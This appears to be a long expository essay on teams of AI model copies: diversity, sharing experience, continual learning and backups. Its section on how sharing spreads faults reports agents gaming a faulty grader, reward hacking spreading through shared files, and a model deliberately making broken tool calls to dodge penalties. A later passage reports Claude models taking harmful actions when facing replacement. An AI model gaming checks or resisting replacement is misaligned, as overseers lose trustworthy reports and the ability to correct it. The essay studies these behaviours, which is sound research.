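The easiest way to make copies differ is to add randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model chooses a less likely word. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. The spread of the copies' answers more than quadrupled, but the answers were still centered on the same wrong value, so the teams' error changed by about 1% at most.

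Different instructions help a little more, at least sometimes. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave copies personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician, and tested them on seven sets of questions about mathematics, logic, medicine and common sense. Eight copies with different personas did as well as 16 without them when the copies voted, and 12 did as well as 16 when they debated. On one set of science questions, personas made the copies' reasoning more varied but did not improve the accuracy of the debates (81.0% with personas, 81.6% without). Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a team a different procedure for breaking an estimate into parts. The error fell by 4.6%, but after allowing for the number of methods they had tested, they could not rule out chance.

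Tools can supply something that a copy's weights lack, but they help only if they address the cause of the errors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had agents list the factors in an estimate and a computer multiply them, the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The agents had been choosing the wrong factors, and multiplying several wrong factors exactly can give a less accurate answer than a rough guess. A tool that fetches a measurement or runs a test is more promising, because its result does not depend on what the copies already believe. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test whether looking up the relevant facts for each question would reduce the shared error.

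Separate experience is the best-supported way to make copies differ. In Bara's experiment, copies of one model read independent memos, and the simple method could safely combine their reports even though the copies had identical weights and instructions. A company could likewise have copies study different suppliers or run different experiments. Their combined judgement would rest on more evidence than any one copy had seen. But the copies would still interpret their findings with the same weights, so they could all draw the same wrong conclusion from different facts.

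Changing the weights can make copies differ more. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI society could train an instance on stored or simulated experience to make it a specialist, then copy the specialist as many times as needed. This would produce several related models, each with its own group of copies. How much they differed would depend on the training. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, retraining a judge from a different random starting point added the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge, so repeating the same training is not enough to make models independent.

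### Two different agents against sixteen alike

Yang and colleagues also combined different models. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and compared four kinds of team. The agents in a team either had the same model and instructions or differed in persona only, in model only, or in both.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones (voting) | Best accuracy at any size (voting) |
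|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Two agents that differed in both model and persona averaged 67.7% across the seven sets of questions, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents. The results for debates were similar. Teams of identical agents improved little beyond about four members, while mixed teams kept improving up to about eight.

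Yang and colleagues explain this with "effective channels", sources of information that do not repeat one another. In their model, each new channel removes a fixed fraction α of the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so after *K* channels at most (1 − α)<sup>*K*</sup> of the original uncertainty remains. An extra copy that reasons like the others costs as much to run as any other agent but hardly increases *K*. The model assumes that channels are independent and equally useful, which real agents seldom are.

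This comparison may overstate the benefit of diversity, because the score for identical agents is an average over teams of each of the three models, including the weakest. A developer would normally pick the best model and copy that. Fortuna and Bertalanič made this stricter comparison. They calculated the results of 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Nearly all did better than the average of their members' single-model teams, but none significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% relative to the average of their single-model teams, and the mixture was about as good as the best of the five.

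Suppose two models have unbiased errors with a correlation of 0.6, and a developer averages one answer from each. The average beats the better model alone only if the weaker model's typical error is no more than about 23% larger. With a bigger gap, the harm from the weaker model's errors outweighs the benefit of its partial independence, unless the developer gives its answers less weight. So a mixture of about equally good models is likely to beat extra copies of any one of them, but if one model is well ahead, it may be better to use it alone.

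### How far identical copies can go

The strongest evidence against pooling identical copies comes from short questions that each copy answered alone or after a brief exchange. Copies that work together for days differ from these because their working memories diverge. The Fermat runs used such copies, but Anthropic did not run a mixed team for comparison.

Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work, which overcomes the limits of any one person, and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copies can clearly work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question how far a group of identical language models, perhaps starting from different instructions, can achieve that diversity. They describe specialisation among today's AI agents as often superficial, because it usually consists of telling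 a general-purpose model to play a role, and think that groups of these agents often gain their efficiency from parallel work instead. They see arguments on both sides about whether this will change.

An experiment could settle the question by giving identical copies and a mixed team the same total compute and the same long task, and letting each copy build up its own experience. The models in the mixed team would need to be about equally capable, so that differences in ability did not decide the result. Yang and colleagues kept the number of calls equal, but their agents answered short questions, and their models were far smaller than those that now work in teams of a thousand.

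## How copies can share what they learn

A copy that spends a week on one company's files learns things that other copies of the same model don't know. The fourth premise is that each copy can benefit from what any of the others has learned. People share experience slowly, by talking, writing and teaching. Software has faster methods, which differ in how much of a copy's experience they transfer.

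### The case for pooling experience

The most ambitious version comes from *What fully automated firms will look like*, a 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, published by his Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel imagines a Google run by "mega-Sundar", a central AI system named after the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive knows a large company mostly through filtered reports, but mega-Sundar would keep creating specialised copies of itself, send them to work across the company, and reabsorb what each had learned. Tesla's driving software already learns from the records of millions of drivers, but Patel expects AI firms to have better methods, including written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal numbers, and edits to particular weights.

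Patel argues that people got ahead by passing knowledge on, but nobody can copy it from one brain to another, so everyone spends years learning what others already know. Citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Patel adds that societies innovate faster when they have more people and those people share ideas easily. A firm of AI copies could have millions of members and pass knowledge between them almost perfectly. The argument is about future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and Patel was only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

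Genewein and colleagues point out that digital systems can store and replay everything they have read and done, and that instances with the same weights can also exchange raw learning signals.

### Written records

The simplest method is a shared record, in which one instance writes down what it has found and others read it into their working memories. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did this with a database. The readers get only the words, so they miss anything the writer left out. This hardly matters for a finished Lean proof, because the proof is complete as written.

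In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan (2026) used a record of written rules to help models improve without changing their weights. After each task, the system turned the outcome, or a person's correction, into a rule, and it retrieved the relevant rules for later tasks. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 started with the same success rates as versions without the record. Their success rates rose as the record grew, while those of the other versions stayed flat.

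Patel doubts that text can carry skill. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) describes a line of students learning the saxophone, each of whom has one session and then leaves notes for the next. No notes would let a beginner play well at the first attempt, however long the line. Patel has seen a milder version of this with Claude Code, which summarises long sessions to save space. Patel wrote for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

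The saxophone comparison is unfair in one respect, because a beginner has none of the skills that playing requires, while a language model already has many skills in its weights, and a note may only need to tell it which one to use. *When Memories Get Good* takes this more hopeful view. Earlier models paid too much attention to stored notes and brought them up where they didn't belong, but newer ones use them better, and the essay predicts that this trend will make notes quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Written records are therefore better for sharing facts, conventions and finished results within a group than for teaching skills that the model lacks.

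### Copying a working memory

An operator can fork an instance instead of passing on a summary, which gives the copy the whole context, including the reasons for each decision. The operator can also pass on the KV cache, so the copy doesn't have to process the text again. Sharing the cache works only between instances with the same weights, because a different model would calculate different numbers from the same text.

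Forking gives one instance's experience to many copies, but it doesn't combine the experience of many copies in one instance. If 1,000 instances each have 100,000 tokens of context, one instance would need a 100-million-token window to hold it all, 100 times the size of a million-token window. It would probably also make more mistakes with its context so full. Someone therefore has to choose what to pass on, which brings back the problem with summaries. Patel suggests in a footnote that this may have a benefit, because condensing an experience into a few words can force the writer to work out what matters in it.

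### Averaging weight updates

Copies can also pool what they learn in their weights. In training, a computer measures the model's error on some examples and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error. These numbers, one per weight, make up the gradient, and training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose that *m* copies with the same weights *w* each have different data, and that *L<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) is the error on copy *i*'s data. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

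(1/*m*) Σ ∇*L<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) = ∇[(1/*m*) Σ *L<sub>i</sub>*(*w*)].

The left side is the average of the copies' gradients, and the right side is the gradient a single copy would get from all the data together. If every copy applies the average, the copies remain identical, and each learns as if it had seen all the data. Developers already train large models on many chips this way.

Sharing gradients requires a lot of communication. One gradient for GLM-5.2 would be as large as its weights, about 1.5 terabytes, and each copy would have to send one at every step. The copies can communicate less by taking many steps on their own data and averaging their weights only occasionally. The equation then no longer holds exactly, because after the first step the copies calculate gradients for different weights.

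Averaging gradients also requires someone to decide what counts as an error, because a gradient describes how to reduce one. That is easy when a copy is predicting the next word of a text, but hard when it has just advised a client and nobody will know for a year whether the advice was good.

### Merging copies that trained apart

The longer copies train separately, the riskier it is to average their weights. A tiny model might multiply its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, whose product should be 4. One copy learns *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and another learns *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. Both are exactly right, but their average, *a* = *b* = 2.5, multiplies the input by 6.25. If the copies had stayed closer together, with weights of 2.1 and 1.905 in one and the reverse in the other, the average would multiply it by about 4.01. Large networks also have many settings of the weights that work equally well,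 and the average of two of them may not work at all.

Copies of one model at least start with the same weights. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took several image-recognition models that had started from the same weights and been trained further with different settings. Averaging the weights of the better ones often produced a model that outperformed each of them. Those models had all trained on the same task, though, and when copies learn different tasks, averaging can dilute what each one learned. If one copy in 100 learns something that changes a weight by 0.01, and the others leave that weight alone, averaging reduces the change to 0.0001. Adding up the copies' changes would keep that change at full size, but would also add up all their side effects.

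Patel acknowledges that combining many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one. He expects developers to solve the problem eventually, but doesn't propose a method in the essay.

There is now some evidence for Patel's idea of editing particular weights. In work by MIT researchers, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised that model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the edit corrected a known fault, and the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra. In another experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but every session started from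 the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Neither experiment moved something one copy had learned into another.

### Training a new model on what copies wrote

Developers can train a new model on what the copies wrote instead of merging their weights. This works even if the weights have diverged, since all the copies produce text. The new model misses anything the copies never wrote down or the developers discarded when selecting the data.

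In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. Patel expects each additional agent to add less. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would seldom encounter anything important that the others had missed.

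Records of what a copy did can also mislead, as Genewein and colleagues point out, citing 2021 work by Pedro Ortega and others. Suppose two drugs each cure a different half of the patients, and a copy that can see a blood test always picks the right one. If the record shows only the drug and the result, a second copy learning from it finds that every patient recovered, whichever drug they got. It may conclude that either drug works for anyone, because the record leaves out the reason for each choice. If it then chooses without the test, half its patients stay ill. The second copy could avoid the mistake if it also saw the test results, or if it tried the drugs itself and saw what happened.

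### Model collapse

Training on generated text carries another risk. In a study posted in 2023 and published in *Nature* in July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version only on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material tends to disappear first, because a limited amount of generated text contains little or none of it for the next model to learn from. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

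In April 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to the 2023 version by arguing that model collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they kept that data and added each generation's output to it, the error stopped growing.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that each generation only has to estimate an average from *T* measurements. Let *v* be the variance of the first generation's error. If every later generation sees only *T* values generated by its predecessor, it inherits the predecessor's error and adds a new one of its own, so after *n* generations the variance is *nv*. If generation *n* instead uses the original measurements and everything generated since, its estimate is the previous estimate plus only 1/*n* of a new error. The variance is then

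*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *v*. After 100 generations, the variance is 100*v* if each generation discards the old data and 1.63*v* if it keeps everything.

If each generation had instead collected *T* new measurements from the world, the variance would have fallen to *v*/100. Keeping the original data prevents a collapse, but the generated data still adds no information about the average. Also in 2024, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of generated data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows.

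Generated text can be useful for training if it contains something new, or if a reliable check has removed the bad parts. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by training on games against itself. It searched ahead before each move, so it played better moves than its first guesses, and the rules determined who had won. The researchers think language models could similarly use extra compute to improve their outputs before the next model trains on them.

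In a more recent test, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as a Brazilian World Cup victory, and had one language model write news articles and questions about them to train another. Inc. Russia reports that after this training, which the researchers call Synapse, a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 53.73% for another method. The training text worked because it contained facts that the model lacked. But the updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking those up in a database still worked better.

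### Why most deployed copies do not learn

Developers could in principle use any of these methods continuously, but most deployed models have frozen weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual process, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. They may later use feedback from users to train a new version, but the released model does not learn from its users.

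One reason not to update a model's weights is that test results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing them costs an operator more than the computation for an update does.

Another problem is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many things in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can make it lose old abilities. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and it is still inevitable in large language models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. It could also affect a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in the same weights.

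Letting each user's copy learn separately is also expensive. A personal set of weights serves only one person, so the chips can't batch that person's text with other people's. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 sequences of text at once, and that a user with a private version might pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. This is a reason to pool what many users' copies learn into one set of weights.

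*Position* (2026) argues that developers should stop freezing their agents, and that many of these agents already receive the feedback they would need to learn, such as whether programmers accept a coding assistant's suggestions.

### What continual learning research has changed

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning without losing what it knew. At least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, now comes close to this in a product by retraining its model Composer on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turns the responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, checks that the model has not got worse, and releases it. In a comparison on real users, the method increased the share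 of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

These gains are small, but every copy of the new version benefits from the work of all the copies before it. Of the systems described in these sources, this is the closest to Patel's central system. Composer's copies pass on much less than Patel imagines, though, because the rewards mainly reflect whether users liked what a copy did, and much of what that copy learned about a particular program may be lost.

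*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In one test the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn, first using tools, then answering financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In the variant tested, the model learns each new task with its previous version as a teacher, which keeps it close to what it already knew.

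Self-distillation did badly when the facts changed. In a test on four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, while it tried to learn the changed ones. A reinforcement learning method, GRPO, made the largest gain on changed facts of any method that updated the weights. But GRPO got worse when the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where much of the reward depends on luck. No method did well on everything, and the ranking might differ for larger models. Copies can pool experience in their weights if developers retrain and test them often, but no method yet lets a model reliably learn from its work without losing what it already knew.

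### How sharing spreads faults

Copies can spread bad ideas through the same channels they use to share good ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the program that graded the answers, and the trick spread through the agents' shared library. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

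Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed a test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that gave the wrong answer for that input.

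When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three OpenAI models.

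| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated without any example. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence.

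Some agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been rejected. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A likely reason is that agents learn from an accepted cheat both that the system allows cheating and how to do it, and the method stays in the file after a rejection.

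The habit of cheating carried over to new problems much more often when agents kept their full conversation than when they received only notes. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, against 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Patel complains that summaries lose detail, but here that loss also removed most of the bad habit.

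Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours and no code carried a label. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but warnings from honest agents that the test was faulty kept it at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate test, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the file labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

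These rates probably don't apply to ordinary teams, because four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could never pass. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But the agents' weights never changed, so reading one another's work was enough to spread the cheating.

When copies pool their experience in weights, a fault can reach all of them with the next update. At one stage, Cursor left invalid tool calls out of the training data for its Composer model. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because doing so avoided a penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Other faults may be harder to find and remove. An operator can delete a bad note from a shared record, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove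 a harmful pattern from a model's weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

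## What is lost when copies are destroyed

The fourth premise also requires that what one instance learns remain available to the group after that instance is gone. When a person dies, any knowledge they never passed on is lost. An AI system's knowledge is stored in its weights, in each instance's working memory and in files, and a failure may damage one of these and leave the others intact.

### What only one instance holds

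Destroying an instance of a model destroys only what that instance alone held. If it was one of 1,000 instances, the other 999 still have the weights, and so does the file from which the operator loaded them. Even if the operator switches off all 1,000, the model loses no ability, because the operator can start 1,000 more from that file.

Working memory is more vulnerable. Much of it, such as the instructions and the files the instance has opened, usually exists elsewhere, but the instance's conclusions and unfinished work may not. Suppose an agent has spent an afternoon looking for a bug and has ruled out nine of ten possible causes without writing anything down. If its process crashes, a new instance has the same skill but must rule out the nine again, so the loss is an afternoon of computing. If a customer had instead told the agent something that nobody recorded, more computing could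 not recover it.

An operator normally shuts down an instance when its session closes. The 16 agents that wrote a C compiler went through nearly 2,000 sessions, and the project continued after each one ended because the code was in files that the next session could read. If one agent's machine had failed during the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the team would have kept every proof the agent had put in the shared repository but lost the agent's unrecorded attempts, including any knowledge of which approaches didn't work.

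Destroying several copies can lose more work than the sum of the losses from destroying each one alone. Suppose a session runs for six hours, the operator forks it into three instances, and each works for another hour. Destroying one instance loses one hour of work, because the other two still hold the first six. Destroying all three loses nine hours, the six they shared plus one from each. In general, the loss is everything the destroyed instances held that no longer exists in a surviving instance or on a disk.

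### Death with a backup

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that copying a virtual mind should be as cheap as copying any software, and that life would therefore lose much of its value. People value a life partly because replacing it takes so much time and work. Someone with a backup might take up a dangerous activity, since at worst they would have to activate yesterday's copy. Hutter suggested that it might even be acceptable to kill AIs if they were abundant or had backups.

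The loss rule can't settle that ethical question, because it measures only information, and a mind might have interests that a backup does not protect. Hutter's argument holds as a claim about what the group loses if the backup is recent and survives whatever destroyed the original. A backup made yesterday lacks anything the original learned today, and one stored on the same disk may be destroyed along with the original.

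### How often to save

Saving more often makes each loss smaller but takes time away from work. Suppose that a save takes *C* minutes, that an instance works for *T* minutes between saves, and that losses come on average every *M* minutes. Saving then takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A loss strikes on average halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 minutes of work, so repeating that work takes up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total overhead is about

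*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The product of the two terms doesn't depend on *T*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) also explains. This gives

*T* = √(2*CM*),

which engineers call the Young–Daly rule, after John Young, who published a version in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006. If saving takes 1 minute and losses come every 1,200 minutes, the instance should work for √2,400, or about 49 minutes, between saves. Saving and repeated work then take up about 4.1% of its time. Saving every 10 minutes costs 10.4%, nearly all of it spent on saving, and saving every four hours also costs 10.4%, nearly all of it spent on repeating lost work. The exact interval matters little, since 30 minutes and 80 minutes both cost about 4.6%.

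Developers already face this problem when they train models. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 55 days of a training run on a cluster of 504 AI chips. When a failure destroyed the running process, training resumed from the last saved state. In the main phase, a save took about 18 seconds and the run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average, so the rule gives a saving interval of 45 minutes. The operators saved about every 134 minutes, which raised the estimated overhead from 1.3% to 2.2%. They lost 22.6 hours of training in 23 abnormal endings, or nearly an hour each time. Loading the saved state and the data then took a median of 31 minutes. The developers of Ling-1T, a language model with a trillion weights, derived the same rule and saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

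Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) note in *Optimal Checkpointing Period* that *N* identical machines together fail *N* times as often as one. Their example is Jaguar, a supercomputer with 45,208 processors that had about one fault a day, although at that rate a single processor would run for some 124 years between faults. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that, in jobs using more than 32 AI chips, the time between failures also falls in inverse proportion to the number of chips.

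The loss depends on whether one failure stops all the copies. In a typical large training run it does, because each machine needs the others' results at every step. If 100 such machines each fail every 1,200 minutes, the run fails every 12 minutes, and the rule gives a save about every 5 minutes. The overhead would be around 40%, and the rule would no longer be accurate, because it requires saves to be short compared with the time between failures, as Aupy and colleagues note. Copies that work on separate parts of a task can save separately. Among 1,000 such agents, one would fail every 1.2 minutes on average, but each failure would lose only about 25 minutes of a single agent's work, so the group would still lose only about 4% of its time.

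### Saving mistakes

The Young–Daly rule assumes that failures are noticed at once, but an agent can make a mistake and keep working until a later check reveals it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the best interval when a check accompanies every save. If a check fails, the agent must redo the whole interval since the last save, rather than half an interval on average. The second term of the overhead therefore becomes *T*/*M*, and the best interval falls to √(*CM*). With the numbers above, that is about 35 minutes instead of 49.

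A recent save can also be a bad place to restart. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check, and then crashes. Restarting from the newest save would restore the failed edit, so the agent should go back to the approved version, provided that the approval still applies. It also needs to know what it did in the outside world. If it crashed just after sending a payment, restoring its earlier state exactly could lead it to pay again.

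In experiments with files and fixed rules about which saves were acceptable, Zhang and Liu showed that a system can restore the wrong save perfectly and still finish the task. Someone who checked only the final document would miss the error. The most recent backup is therefore not always the best, and a group may do better with an older one that somebody has checked.

### When extra copies stop helping

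A backup must also survive to be useful. Suppose three instances or disks each hold the same item, and each has a 10% chance of being destroyed before anyone can replace it. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.1³ = 0.001.

Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a single event that destroys every copy, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance of losing the item then rises from 0.001 to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, which is about 21 times as high.

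| Copies of the item | Chance of loss, independent failures only | Chance of loss with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% |

A fourth copy in the same place would reduce the risk of losing every copy only from 2.10% to 2.01%. A fourth copy that the common cause can't affect, with the same 10% risk of its own, would reduce it to 0.21%. Adding one copy stored separately therefore reduces the risk far more than adding any number stored together, just as one judge with independent evidence can improve a vote more than many identical judges.

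### What can strike every copy at once

Identical copies have the same weaknesses. A malicious web page that can get one instance to delete its own files can probably do the same to any other instance that reads the page. Software faults are also shared, since every copy runs the same code.

Copies may also depend on one provider for their chips, power or storage. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a storage problem that stopped 480 chips at once but destroyed nothing. When 60 machines tried to start training together, their many small requests overwhelmed their shared storage system, and a step that should have taken minutes took more than eight hours. No machine's own traffic looked unusual, and the problem had not appeared in smaller tests. After the operators changed how the machines read their files, the step took less than eight minutes.

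A shared record protects a discovery from the loss of the instance that made it, but the record can also fail. In the 1,000-agent proof, losing the database would have erased the whole team's assignments and notes. Operators often keep a second, constantly updated copy of a database, which protects against a broken disk. But if an agent deletes the notes by mistake, the second copy loses them too within moments. Recovering them takes an older snapshot, preferably one the agents cannot change.

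Finally, a developer can withdraw a model, which ends every instance on the developer's servers. Copies on other people's machines would keep running, whether users downloaded an open-weight model or a system installed itself there, as in the self-replication tests. A flaw in the weights would still affect all those copies.

### What happens to retired models

Developers regularly withdraw older models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing a model costs far less than running it, so a developer can withdraw a model without deleting it. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

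Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers still want to study old ones. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic added, more speculatively, that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It therefore also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcript, though it did not promise to act on the model's preferences.

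According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and it was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic made an exception for this popular model and kept it available after retirement, but The Decoder reports that the company made no similar commitment for future models.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights protects them when a model is withdrawn, but not if the company ceases to exist. thezvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* points out this risk and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights until they are safe to release. Open-weight models need such a promise less, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them. The promise also doesn't cover what individual instances learned in their sessions.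 A retirement interview might record a little of that, but most of it exists only in whatever files users and developers have kept. Weights are useful only with a program that can run them on the chips available, so an archive has to preserve that program too.

### Protection against loss or more knowledge

A group can protect information by storing it several times, but then it has less room for other information. Suppose three stores each hold one unit. If all three hold the same unit, the group has only one unit, but it can lose any two stores and still have it. If each holds a different unit, the group has three units, but losing any store loses one of them.

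The group can also hold two units, *A* and *B*, and keep both if any one store fails. The first store holds *A*, the second holds *B*, and the third records a 1 at each position where *A* and *B* differ and a 0 where they agree. If *A* is 1011 and *B* is 0110, the third store holds 1101. If the first store fails, comparing *B* with 1101 in the same way gives 1011, which is *A*.

| Units known | Stores that can fail |
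|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

If the group can lose *d* of its *n* stores without losing any information, the remaining *n* − *d* stores must be enough to recover everything. They hold at most *n* − *d* units, so the group could not have held more distinct information than that, however it was arranged.

Copies of an AI system face a trade-off between holding more information and keeping it when instances are destroyed, mainly in working memory. If a thousand instances have all read the same documents, 999 can be destroyed without losing the contents, but the group holds no more than one instance could. If each has read something different, the group holds a thousand times as much but loses part of it with every instance destroyed. Disk storage makes this trade-off much easier. An instance's 100,000 tokens of text take up only about 400 kilobytes, so an operator could store three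 copies of the text from all 1,000 instances on a cheap memory card. But a stored transcript does not help with the task until an instance reads it, which uses up working memory again.

Human groups have a similar problem, but they can't store copies of their members on disk. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (2023) suggests that a population divided into specialised guilds can have a larger total repertoire of skills, because its members' skills overlap less. But such a population is also more likely to lose a skill, because fewer people have it.

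### How a small population can lose skills

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom Patel cited on the advantages of large populations, argued that a shrinking population can lose skills even if nobody dies with knowledge that no one else has. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how this happens. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of these learners, who is likely to be more skilled when there are more of them.

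Let α be how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and β a measure of how much the learners' results vary. Henrich showed that the population's average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The first term pulls skill down, and the second pushes it up. Skill grows only if the number of learners exceeds

*N*\* = e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>.

A skill that is hard to copy has a high ratio of α to β. Maintaining a skill takes about 230 learners if the ratio is 6 and about 1,670 if it is 8. If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 800, the skill with a ratio of 6 keeps improving, while the one with a ratio of 8 declines a little in each generation. The decline stops only when people settle for a simpler version that they can copy more accurately.

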